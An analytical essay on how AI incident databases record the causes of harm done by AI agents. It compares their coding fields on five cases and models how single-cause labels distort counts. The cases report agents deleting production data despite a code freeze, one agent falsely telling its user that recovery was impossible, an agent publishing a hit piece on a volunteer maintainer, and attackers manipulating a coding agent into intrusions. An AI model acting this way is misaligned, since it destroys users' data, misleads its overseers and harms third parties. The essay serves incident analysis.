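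AIM fills in the autonomy level irregularly. In mid-September 2026, 8 of the 20 newest entries in its search results had one. In early December, none of the newest 20 in AIM's list did, and a few days later one did, an entry about Tesla's plans for self-driving cars. These lists are not random samples, and the decline may reflect a change in the pipeline.

Entries about agents are just as uneven. A September entry about OpenAI and Anthropic systems that had escaped their controls had the highest autonomy level, while one about Muse, Meta's agent for booking flights and making purchases, had no level. A December entry about agentic hacking tools had none either. The separate pages for the agent incidents discussed above do not show a level, though the site may display it only in search results. An analyst who relied on the autonomy level to find agent incidents would miss many of them.

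Even a complete field would record only part of the configuration. The shop owner's agent should have needed approval to delete live data, but the hosting company lacked a check, so the agent acted without approval. A coder would probably choose the highest level, because nobody approved the deletion. The same level would apply if the owner had deliberately turned off the approval step.

### The common reporting framework

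The OECD has designed a field for joint causes. In their 2025 framework for reporting AI incidents, Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four schemes, including AIM and the AIID, and reduced them to 29. Seven of these bear most directly on cause, responsibility or human involvement.

| No. | What the criterion records | Answer format | Field in AIM entries |
|---|---|---|---|
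| 3 | How the AI system relates to the incident | Several choices, plus text | No |
| 9 | Organisations that developed or deployed the system | Text | No |
| 13 | Link to unintended or wrongful use | Tick box, plus text | No |
| 21 | Link to training data | Tick box, plus text | No |
| 22 | Link to the AI model | Tick box, plus text | No |
| 24 | Link to the interaction of several AI systems | Tick box, plus text | No |
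| 26 | Maximum autonomy level | One choice | Sometimes |

Criterion 3 is the most important one here and the only mandatory one in the table. Three of its options describe the AI system's role: "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "failure to act". The others are human error, overreliance or intentional misuse, non-compliance with the law, and "other". Perset and colleagues write that these links "are not mutually exclusive" and invite people who submit reports to select all that apply. A report can therefore have several cause labels, which the MIT Entity field does not allow.

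Someone reporting the shop owner's loss could select "direct cause" for the agent's choice and "human error" for the missing check. The second label doesn't fit perfectly, because the framework describes developer error as a mistake in developing the AI, and the hosting company forgot the check in its ordinary software. The administrator key is harder to place, because operator error covers a slip but not a deliberate choice. If the owner had trusted the agent too much, the reporter could select overreliance. If she had weighed the risk and accepted it, the reporter would need to select "other" and add a sentence of explanation.

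One part of criterion 3 still requires a ranking. The AI system is a "direct cause" if it was the "primary reason" for the incident, and a "contributing factor" if its role was supportive or secondary. A reporter who thinks the agent, the key and the missing check mattered equally has no neutral way to record the agent's part. The other options don't require a ranking. "Human error", for example, covers a mistake whether it was the main cause or a minor one. But it also combines the errors of developers, operators and users, so a total for it would not show which group needs to change its practice.

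The framework has no separate criterion for intent, which appears only in the option for misuse and, less directly, in the tick box for unintended or wrongful use. It also has no criterion for permissions, approval steps or backups, though a reporter could describe them under the actions taken to prevent or limit harm.

Perset and colleagues did not intend the framework to replace a full investigation. They suggest that some regions or sectors may need further guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with privileged access. This is sensible because members of the public who report incidents rarely have the agent's logs.

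They also wrote that AIM should tag events from the media according to the framework. AIM has adopted several of its criteria, including harm type, industry, business function and task, but its entries still lack a field for criterion 3. The OECD also plans to accept reports from outside. Its *From deepfake scams to biased AI* lists the connection between the AI system and the incident among the details these reports must include. The submission process is still under development, according to the methodology page.

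AIM could add criterion 3 without waiting for outside reports, since its model already writes about malfunction, misuse and safeguards and could select the matching options. The strongest reason for caution is that the model might choose causes from the first few days of news. If nobody revised those choices, AIM's totals would look precise but be based on early guesses. The field would be more useful if it could be corrected later or allowed "not yet known".

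### Fourteen themes in the news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the media reports in the OECD's collection into 14 thematic clusters and tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. It finds that some themes are gaining attention, some attract it intermittently and others are declining.

The abstract lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, but does not mention agents. A theme such as cyberattacks can include both a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank and an agent that breaks into a company during a test, so a rise in that theme could not show whether agents were becoming more dangerous or criminals more active. The shares also measure press attention, so a theme's share can fall while the number of harmful events stays the same.

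The paper came out before most of the 2026 agent incidents described above. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) reported "a pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in their roundup for February to April, alongside the usual deepfake scams. Editors can point out such a cluster in a roundup, but AIM has no field for selecting these incidents directly. The closest task label is "goal-driven organisation", but AIM also used it for a naval drone and labelled the GPT-5.6 deletions "content generation" instead.

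### AIAAIC's fields

The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope than AIM. According to its own description, quoted in the research blog beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, it covers events "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms and automation. An event can relate to a system without being caused by it, so a public dispute about a system can qualify. The description lists spreadsheet filters for location, industry, technology, system, "transparency type" and, with a premium membership, impacts, but none for cause.

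*Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of incident databases, lists one AIAAIC field under responsible parties, "Operator(s)". At that time, the AIID had separate fields for the system's developer, other named entities and the party responsible for the system. The shop owner would fit in an operator field because she put the agent to work. Her name there would not show what access she gave the agent or whether she was at fault, and the hosting company would again have no obvious place.

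Researchers studying the causes of AIAAIC's cases have built their own categories. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the repository and developed a taxonomy of causes, responsible entities, sources of disclosure and impacts. The sample included confirmed harms as well as cases that had only drawn government investigation or public criticism. AIAAIC's cases can therefore be classified by cause, but a coder has to read each one.

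AIAAIC's Charlie Pownall also co-authored *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). Because the taxonomy classifies harms, it could help a coder describe what the shop owner and her customers lost, but the coder would need a different scheme to record why they lost it.

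## Five agent incidents as the databases record them

The shop owner's case is invented, so its facts are not in doubt. In real incidents, some facts come only from the injured user, from a company defending its reputation, or from text the agent generated when someone asked it what had happened. The agent's text is the weakest evidence, because a language model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action.

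In four of the five cases below, an agent did damage that probably nobody wanted. In the other, attackers deliberately used an agent to do harm. The comparison uses the AIID, whose causal codes are machine-assigned, and the OECD's AIM. Searches found no AIAAIC page on the Replit or OpenClaw case. Such gaps are common. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both repositories.

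### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent and posting about it on social media. The agent deleted a production (live) database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune reported that month that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

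When Lemkin asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked in response to empty queries and broken an instruction to wait for human approval. It also told him that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent's account of why it deleted the data deserves no more trust than its statement about the rollback, so "panic" should not count as a known cause.

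Lemkin's posts are the main source for the freeze, the repeated instructions and his complaint that the agent filled the gap with invented data. The deletion is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

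The configuration mattered in two ways. An agent doing development work could reach live data, and the freeze seems to have been an instruction rather than a technical barrier. Replit addressed both by automatically separating development and production databases and starting work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. Replit controlled both parts, so most of the configuration was the vendor's rather than Lemkin's. The agent's decision was to run the destructive commands.

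The plain error is harder to identify. Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", which suggests the missing separation was an oversight, but Replit may not have built it yet. The false statement about the rollback was clearly an error. It came too late to cause the deletion, but it was a contributing factor because it delayed the recovery. Lemkin's trust in the statement added to the delay, and he told Fortune he would challenge such an answer in future. Masad said the platform already had backups and a one-click restore.

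*Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database has the codes "AI" for Entity, "unintentional" for Intent, "post-deployment" for Timing and "lack of capability or robustness" for the subdomain. The Entity code is unsurprising, because that field depends on how reports present the cause, and all five headlines in the record attribute the deletion of the data to the AI tool or Replit. The subdomain fits less well, because the agent was evidently capable of operating a database and, by Lemkin's account, it failed by ignoring a restriction.

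The AIID's editors list Replit as both developer and deployer, and Lemkin only as a harmed party. Lemkin could also be a deployer under the AIID's definition, since he selected and used the agent. But the editors' choice reflects who controlled most of the configuration, which none of the causal codes show.

The explanation generated by AIM's model attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", although nobody in the case acted maliciously. Lemkin's reliance on the agent's word might count as misuse in the older, human-factors sense, but the explanation doesn't mention it. "Misuse" may refer to the agent's own violation of its instructions. The OECD entry also describes the data loss as "permanent", but Lemkin had recovered the data. This error affects the analysis of causes too, because the false statement about the rollback would have made no difference if the data had been gone for good.

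### PocketOS and the broad token

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it lost its production database while an agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and it reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway using a broadly scoped API token, a credential that lets one program give commands to another. The volume-level backups disappeared too.

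PocketOS's founder, Crane (2026), reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The "confession" is the agent's written list of the safety rules it had violated. Like the Replit agent's reply, it cannot establish why the agent acted as it did. At most it is evidence that the agent's instructions included those rules. AIM's summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but this may also come from the agent's own explanation.

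Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. Someone reposted the opening of Crane's post on a forum for the FreeBSD operating system, where readers picked out different but plausible main causes. One asked who would give an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. Another thought that one command to the hosting provider should not be able to erase an entire dataset so easily.

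A token with a narrower scope would have made the command fail, and an agent that stopped to ask would have given Crane a chance to refuse. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the deletion far less serious, though they would not have prevented it. Railway later patched its safeguards, which suggests that a check was missing, as in the shop owner's case. It is less clear whether the token's broad scope was the customer's configuration or the host's design choice. That depends on whether Railway offered a narrower kind of token that PocketOS could have used.

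The AIID's causal codes for this incident are identical to those for the Replit incident, so the codes alone don't distinguish the two, although they call for different precautions. Replit ran both the agent and the platform that held the data, so it could separate development from production by itself. At PocketOS, the coding tool, the model, the hosting and the data belonged to four different companies, so each could fix only part of the problem. Lemkin restored his data alone, while Crane needed Railway's help.

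The AIID's other fields show some of this. The editors list PocketOS and Crane as deployers, whereas in the Replit case they listed the vendor. They mention the token's scope in the description and list Railway's interface among the implicated systems. But they don't list Railway itself as a developer or deployer, even though the design of its tokens, deletions and backups may have determined how much PocketOS lost.

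AIM's explanation focuses on the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the data. Neither it nor the summary in the OECD entry covers the token's scope or why one action could also destroy the backups. A reader would reasonably conclude that the remedy is a better-behaved agent. The entry also lists "Real estate" as one of PocketOS's industries, probably because the model classified "rental" as renting flats instead of cars. That is an easy mistake with a short summary, but a human editor would probably have caught it.

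### Kiro and the AWS outage

In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the companies involved at least agreed that an agent had done the damage and that the problem lay with the agent. Amazon disputed this about an interruption at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

In February 2026, the Financial Times first reported an outage at Amazon, citing four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's agentic coding tool, make certain changes to a system. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, although such approval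 would have been normal. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

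The press mostly blamed the agent. The AIID's record includes The Verge's headline *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), and Gizmodo's headline described an "AI-caused outage" that Amazon had pinned on humans. Both headlines treat the AI as the established cause and present Amazon's explanation as an attempt to shift blame.

An engineer with the same permissions could probably have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon argued, which shows that the permissions were needed for the outage. But the agent's choice may also have mattered, because an engineer might well have chosen a smaller repair. If the employees' account is right, the outage needed both the wide permissions and Kiro's decision, so "user error" and "AI error" are each only part of the explanation.

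The employees' account also has weak points. The sources are anonymous, and the newspaper doesn't explain what happened to Kiro's default request for authorisation. If the engineer saw and approved a request to delete the environment, a person chose the action, and it wasn't an agent decision in the sense used here. However, the senior employee said that engineers let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that no one approved the deletion.

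Even a single verb can move the cause from one party to another. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which suggests that the agent got around a control. In the Financial Times's account, the engineers did not require the sign-off, which makes its absence part of the configuration. The permissions are also hard to classify, because they were both configuration and error. Amazon deliberately gave agents their operators' access, but by its own account this engineer had too much access by mistake. Amazon's remedies, which include mandatory peer review and staff training, would help with either kind of problem.

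The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both versions of events, and one of its five reports is Amazon's rebuttal. The codes are the same as for Replit and PocketOS, including "AI" for Entity and "lack of capability or robustness" for the subdomain. The Entity field has no value for a disputed cause, so the classifier could hardly have recorded the disagreement. Four of the five headlines present the AI tool as the cause, so "AI" fairly reflects the coverage, but it is not a finding that Amazon was wrong.

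AIM's summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) mentions Amazon's account but adds that the autonomous actions of the tool, Kiro, "were central to the events". The model's explanation leaves out Amazon's account and attributes the outage directly to a malfunction, although Amazon and its employees disagreed about whether Kiro malfunctioned.

The entry also attributes at least two outages to Kiro. According to three of the employees, the earlier outage involved a different product, Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. The summary calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although according to the employees, the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and its permissions covered them. The explanation counts the interruption as harm to critical infrastructure, but Amazon says that it affected only the cost tool and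 that computing, storage and databases kept running.

### The OpenClaw agent and the volunteer maintainer

Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes a different kind of damage. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, because the project required contributions to come from people. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent work for long periods with little supervision. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims. The agent later posted an apology.

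About a week later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, printed the operator's statement and SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. These are the only sources for the description of the agent's setup in the next two paragraphs.

The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, switched between models from several companies, and had instructions to find bugs, propose fixes and blog often about its work. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they had responded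 to the bad feedback only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

SOUL.md describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and not "stand down". Its one firm rule is not to be unpleasant or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game". The file also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own configuration.

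One could read this as a harm caused jointly by configuration and an agent's decision. If posts had required approval before publication, the operator would have had a chance to stop this one, and if the agent had accepted the rejection, it would not have written the post. Error played a smaller part. The post's false statements made it more damaging, but an accurate post attacking a volunteer by name could still have hurt him.

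It is uncertain whether the agent made a decision at all. Shambaugh put the probability at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is a record of the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the post eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a brief instruction from the operator, who could send messages throughout. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has since deleted the virtual machine, so it may never be possible to check.

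The codes for intent would depend largely on which account is true. If the operator ordered the attack, a coder would choose "human" and "intentional". If the operator was careless, the operator did not intend the harm, but the agent's post was still aimed at Shambaugh and was not an accident like a mistyped path. As of June 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373*, had no taxonomy classifications, so an analysis of the Intent field at that time would have left out one of the clearest examples of why intent is difficult to code.

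The record does identify the participants, but its editors take the unusual step of listing both an unknown person and the agent itself, MJ Rathbun, as deployers. The agent had said in a comment, in effect, that it had deployed itself, but the same comment mentioned an operator, and Shambaugh considered it confused. Putting the agent in the same field as the person who set it up blurs the difference between what that person configured and what the agent decided. The editors also list SOUL.md among the implicated systems, so researchers can at least see that a personality file was involved.

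In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's description of the incident still called the operator unidentified. This is strictly correct, because nobody has published the operator's name. But the description does not mention that the operator had come forward, even though Shambaugh's post about it is one of the record's six reports. A researcher who reads only the description will learn nothing about the configuration.

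Searches found no AIM entry on the case, although the monitor was covering OpenClaw at the time. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) dates from the same week. AIM may lack an entry because it depends on news articles, whereas the AIID accepts a blog post by the person harmed. Four of the six reports in the AIID's record are posts on Shambaugh's blog, and a fifth is a retraction by the technology site Ars Technica, whose reporter had used AI that invented quotations from Shambaugh. The AIID's editors gave the invented quotations a separate incident number.

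### The espionage campaign using Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation in which the human intent was clear. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and assessed with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

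The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* has the codes "human" and "intentional". But according to the description, the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the intrusions, and the AI reportedly carried out several stages independently. The incident's subdomain in the MIT taxonomy is "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Espionage is a form of surveillance, but the taxonomy also has a subdomain for cyberattacks, which seems closer.

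The "human" label correctly identifies who intended the harm. According to an article from The Register in the AI Incident Database, a person selected the targets. The campaign would not have happened without the attackers, and even when the agent chose its next step, it was working towards a goal they had set.

Without an agent, the attackers could probably still have attacked some of the same organisations, since state-backed groups broke into computer systems long before language models existed. But they would have needed more people or more time, and might have reached fewer targets, so the agent was at least a contributing factor. Many of its actions also qualify as agent decisions, because no person chose them one by one. The attackers' arrangements for running the agent were the configuration, so this harm too was jointly caused, with a malicious configuration.

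Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent measures how much of the work the AI did, not its share of the causation. The record includes an Ars Technica report that outside researchers questioned the figure, and a report from the security site CyberScoop that the campaign "still required a ton of human work". The dispute does not affect the Entity code, which would likely be "Human" whether the agent had done 10 percent of the work or 90.

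The label hides the agent's part in this campaign from anyone who looks only at the causal codes. Those codes are the same as for a fraud in which someone used AI to make one fake recording. The editors also list Claude Code and the class "AI agent systems" among the implicated systems, so a search for agent incidents would find the record, but a chart of the Entity field would count the incident as caused by people.

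Security researchers have had the same problem classifying attacks. In 2026 Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no identifiers for an AI system coordinating a whole attack or changing its plan without human direction, which is what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

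In AIM, the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) gives as its main explanation that hackers misused the system to carry out operations autonomously. "Misuse" has its ordinary security meaning here, and the explanation covers both the human intent and the agent's activity, so it describes joint causation better than the AIID's codes do.

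AIM's explanations for individual articles are less consistent. Many mention the attackers' use or misuse of the system, and some emphasize its autonomous operation. One cites "misuse and malfunction (hallucinations)" as helping to enable the attacks, although false output would more plausibly have hindered the attackers. At least three articles in the entry concern Anthropic's work on political bias in Claude, which the company published on the same day, and are unrelated to the campaign. AIM's model correctly labelled them as complementary information, but they remained in the entry.

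### The five records side by side

The table notes where a fact rests on one side's account. "Capability" stands for the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness".

| Incident | Configuration | Agent decision | Plain error | AIID codes | Cause in AIM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Development agent could reach live data; freeze apparently not enforced by software | Deleted the database despite the freeze (freeze and instructions: Lemkin's account) | False statement about the rollback; possibly the missing separation | AI, unintentional, capability | "Malfunction and misuse" |
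| PocketOS, April 2026 | Broad token; backups lost with the volume | Deleted the volume during a staging task | Probably a missing check at Railway | AI, unintentional, capability | "Autonomous decision" |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Engineer's permissions passed to the agent; no second approval (employees' account) | Deleted and recreated the environment (employees' account) | Engineer's access broader than expected (Amazon's account) | AI, unintentional, capability | "Malfunction" |
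| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Combative personality file; no review before publication (operator's account) | Researched and attacked the maintainer, probably without direction | False claims in the post, which added to the harm | None by June 2026 | No entry found |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Attackers set up the agent for intrusions (Anthropic's account) | Chose and carried out many of the steps (Anthropic's account; extent disputed) | None identified as necessary | Human, intentional, disinformation and surveillance | "Misuse" by hackers |

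## How naming one cause changes the counts

The AIID codes the Entity as "AI" for the Replit, PocketOS and Kiro incidents, although permissions mattered in each case and a plain error may also have contributed. Three cases are too few to show how much such codes change a database's totals. Measuring that would require many incidents whose causes are all known, and no public database has these, so the example below uses invented numbers.

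### One hundred invented incidents

Suppose a database contains 100 harmful incidents involving AI agents, and investigators have found every cause of each one. As in the shop owner's case, removing any one of an incident's listed causes would have prevented the harm.

| Contributions | Incidents (invented) |
|---|---|
| Configuration only | 10 |
| Agent decision only | 15 |
| Plain error only | 15 |
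| Configuration and agent decision | 25 |
| Agent decision and plain error | 10 |
| Configuration and plain error | 5 |
| All three | 20 |

Configuration contributed to 60 incidents, agent decisions to 70 and plain errors to 50. These figures add up to 180, more than the number of incidents, because 60 incidents were jointly caused and are each counted two or three times.

Suppose the database accepts only one cause per incident. The 40 incidents with a single cause are easy to code, but the coders need a rule for the rest. The simplest rule is an order of priority. For example, they might name the agent's decision if there was one, otherwise the error, and the configuration only if there was no other cause. The next table shows the totals under three such orders.

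| Order of priority | Configuration | Agent decision | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, then error, then configuration | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Configuration, then agent, then error | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Error, then configuration, then agent | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Configuration accounts for 10 percent of the same incidents if coders put it last and 60 percent if they put it first. A newspaper using this database could report that agents cause 70 percent of incidents, or that they cause 15 percent and ordinary mistakes cause half.

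Real coders seldom follow a strict order, but as long as they name only causes that were present, the total for each cause will fall between the number of incidents where it acted alone and the number where it contributed at all. That range is 10 to 60 for configuration, 15 to 70 for agent decisions, and 15 to 50 for errors.

Readers cannot tell from a count of main causes how many incidents each cause contributed to. If configuration was the main cause of 10 incidents in 100, it may have contributed to only those 10 or to all 100. The MIT Entity field has the same limitation. It listed AI as the cause of about 71 percent of 988 incidents but did not record how many of those also had a human cause.

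### Why preventable shares can exceed 100 percent

Epidemiologists met this problem when they tried to divide diseases among their causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a "sufficient cause" as a complete mechanism, a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. Each member of the set is a component cause, and the mechanism fails without it. The shop owner's administrator key, the agent's choice and the missing check were components of one mechanism.

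Rothman and Greenland illustrate the consequences with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who both smoke and drink have 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. Drinkers who don't smoke have 3, and smokers who don't drink have 4. If the people with both habits had never smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so 75 percent of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk, they would have had 4, so 67 percent are attributable to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142 percent because some cases required both habits, and removing either habit would have prevented them.

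People who ignore this overlap often assume that the shares for different causes can't add up to more than 100 percent. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each case has only one cause. In the invented database, users' configuration contributes to 60 percent of incidents and agents contribute to 70 percent. An agent's maker would make the critics' mistake by arguing that agents can contribute to at most the remaining 40 percent.

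Of the 100 incidents, a perfect safeguard against bad configuration would prevent 60, agents that always made acceptable decisions would prevent 70, and software without missing checks or other errors would prevent 50. These figures add up to 180 because more than one of the safeguards would prevent some of the incidents. If a company adopts the safeguards one after another, each new one has fewer incidents left to prevent. For example, correcting configuration first prevents 60 incidents, better agent decisions then prevent another 25, and removing errors prevents the last 15.

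These are the same figures that coders get when they put configuration first, then agent decisions, then errors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, study the medical equivalent, where the share of disease that a risk factor accounts for depends on which other factors doctors have already removed. An order of priority for labels is therefore an unstated assumption about the order of repairs. Fixing errors prevents 15 incidents, the number under "plain error", only if everything else has already been fixed. Fixing errors first prevents 50.

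The difference can lead a company to buy the wrong safeguard. Suppose it can spend $20,000 to narrow its agents' permissions, which would remove the configuration problem, or $100,000 on agents that reliably stop and ask. If it trusts labels that put agent decisions first, narrower permissions seem to prevent 10 incidents at $2,000 each, and the better agents 70 at about $1,400 each. In fact, narrower permissions would prevent 60 incidents at about $330 each. After that change, the better agents would prevent only 25 more, at $4,000 each.

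How important a cause looks also depends on what varies around it. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of them susceptible, will think the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white corn will blame the diet. Similarly, a company that gives every agent an administrator key and compares several models will probably see the model as the decisive factor, while a company that uses one model with many kinds of key will probably see the key as decisive. Each would be right about its own incidents, but a third company couldn't use either finding to predict what share of its own losses would come from the model or the key.

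This arithmetic simplifies how real safeguards work. Most safeguards stop only some of the incidents they are meant to prevent, and changing one cause can affect another. Ferguson and colleagues note that a better diet can also lower blood pressure, which changes how much a later blood pressure treatment can achieve. With agents, the side effect could be harmful. For example, if a company adds approval steps everywhere, users may start approving requests without reading them.

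The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to different causes, is a large-scale example of how single labels affect such estimates. It assigns one "proximal" cause to each unit of loss. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* traces this practice to the clinical requirement to record a single cause for each death, and argues that it makes causes falsely appear independent. If causes were independent, removing one would reduce losses by exactly the share attributed to it. That is rarely true of diseases, and it is not true of the invented incidents.

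### Rules for naming a main cause

Coders who have to name one cause often choose whatever failed last. Rothman and Greenland compare this habit to treating a switch as the only cause of a light coming on. The light also needs power, good wiring and a working bulb, but the switch usually acts last.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used a similar rule when it investigated 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators normally named one "critical reason" for each crash, which is often the last failure in the chain of events. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), they assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not intended as the cause of the crash. It added that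 investigators had mostly judged vehicles by their visible parts, so they could have missed internal faults. But a resident of Weston, Maine, told state legislators that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents and mechanical failure only 2 percent, and argued that no data support vehicle safety inspections.

The *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006), from the US trucking regulator FMCSA, describes an earlier study that recorded more than the critical reason. Inspectors examined each truck thoroughly, and coders could also record about 1,000 "associated factors". The study estimated that, nationally, vehicle faults of all kinds were the critical reason for about 8,000 trucks, but about 41,000 trucks had brake problems. FMCSA explains that the driver is usually the last person who can prevent a crash. If a tired driver with worn brakes reacts too late, coders are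 likely to record the driver's reaction as the critical reason.

However, coders included bad brakes in the larger figure whenever they were present, without judging whether they had contributed to the crash. By the same method, they recorded that 26 percent of the truck drivers were using prescription drugs. Listing every factor present can exaggerate a cause as badly as using a single label can understate it, so coders who record several causes still need to apply the but-for test to each one.

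Under a last-failure rule, coders would rarely name configuration as the cause of an incident involving an agent, because configuration is by definition in place beforehand. In the shop owner's case, they would name the hosting company's missing check, or the agent's delete command if they treated the missing check as background.

Researchers who debug systems of several cooperating agents usually look for the earliest mistake instead. In *ReCast* (2026), the starting point is the log of a failed task. For each step, the question is whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that point and the system had then continued from there. A step that passes this test is a "decisive error", and the earliest one is the root cause:

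t* = min { t : correcting step t would have turned the failure into a success }

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule and acknowledges that a failed run may contain several decisive errors. In *ReCast*, the root cause is "unique by definition", but other steps may also contain errors. The root cause is unique because the definition includes the word "earliest", not because of anything found by examining the failure.

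If the shop owner's agent first wrote a plan to delete the database and later issued the command, correcting either step would have saved the records. Under *ReCast*, the root cause would be the plan, because it came first. The administrator key could not be the root cause, nor could any other configuration, because *ReCast* considers only the model's own actions. *DCFA* (2026) defends a focus on the decisive error as "the most actionable point" for repairing a failed task. That is a good reason for a developer who can change the agent's behaviour, but the shop owner can't, so her most actionable point would be the key.

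*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to public incidents. It codes 62 documented failures of AI agents, 35 of them from the AIID, using four layers of control: the individual agent (layer 1), interactions between agents (layer 2), human oversight (layer 3), and operations such as deployment, monitoring and the ability to undo changes (layer 4). When a failure involves several layers, its primary code is the first layer that would have stopped the failure by working properly, and the coders record the rest as secondary codes.

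In practice, the rule puts the layers in order of priority. An incident goes to layer 1 if a well-designed individual agent could have stopped the failure, even if human oversight also broke down.

| Layer | Share as primary code | Share as primary or secondary code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individual agent | 84% | 85% |
| 2. Interactions between agents | 11% | 27% |
| 3. Human oversight | 3% | 69% |
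| 4. Operations | 2% | 79% |

Telukunta and colleagues expected more primary codes in layers 2 and 3 than they found. They explain that their rule pushes incidents towards layer 1 "by construction", and point out that 82 percent of the incidents have at least one secondary code. Someone who saw only the primary codes would conclude that operations hardly matter.

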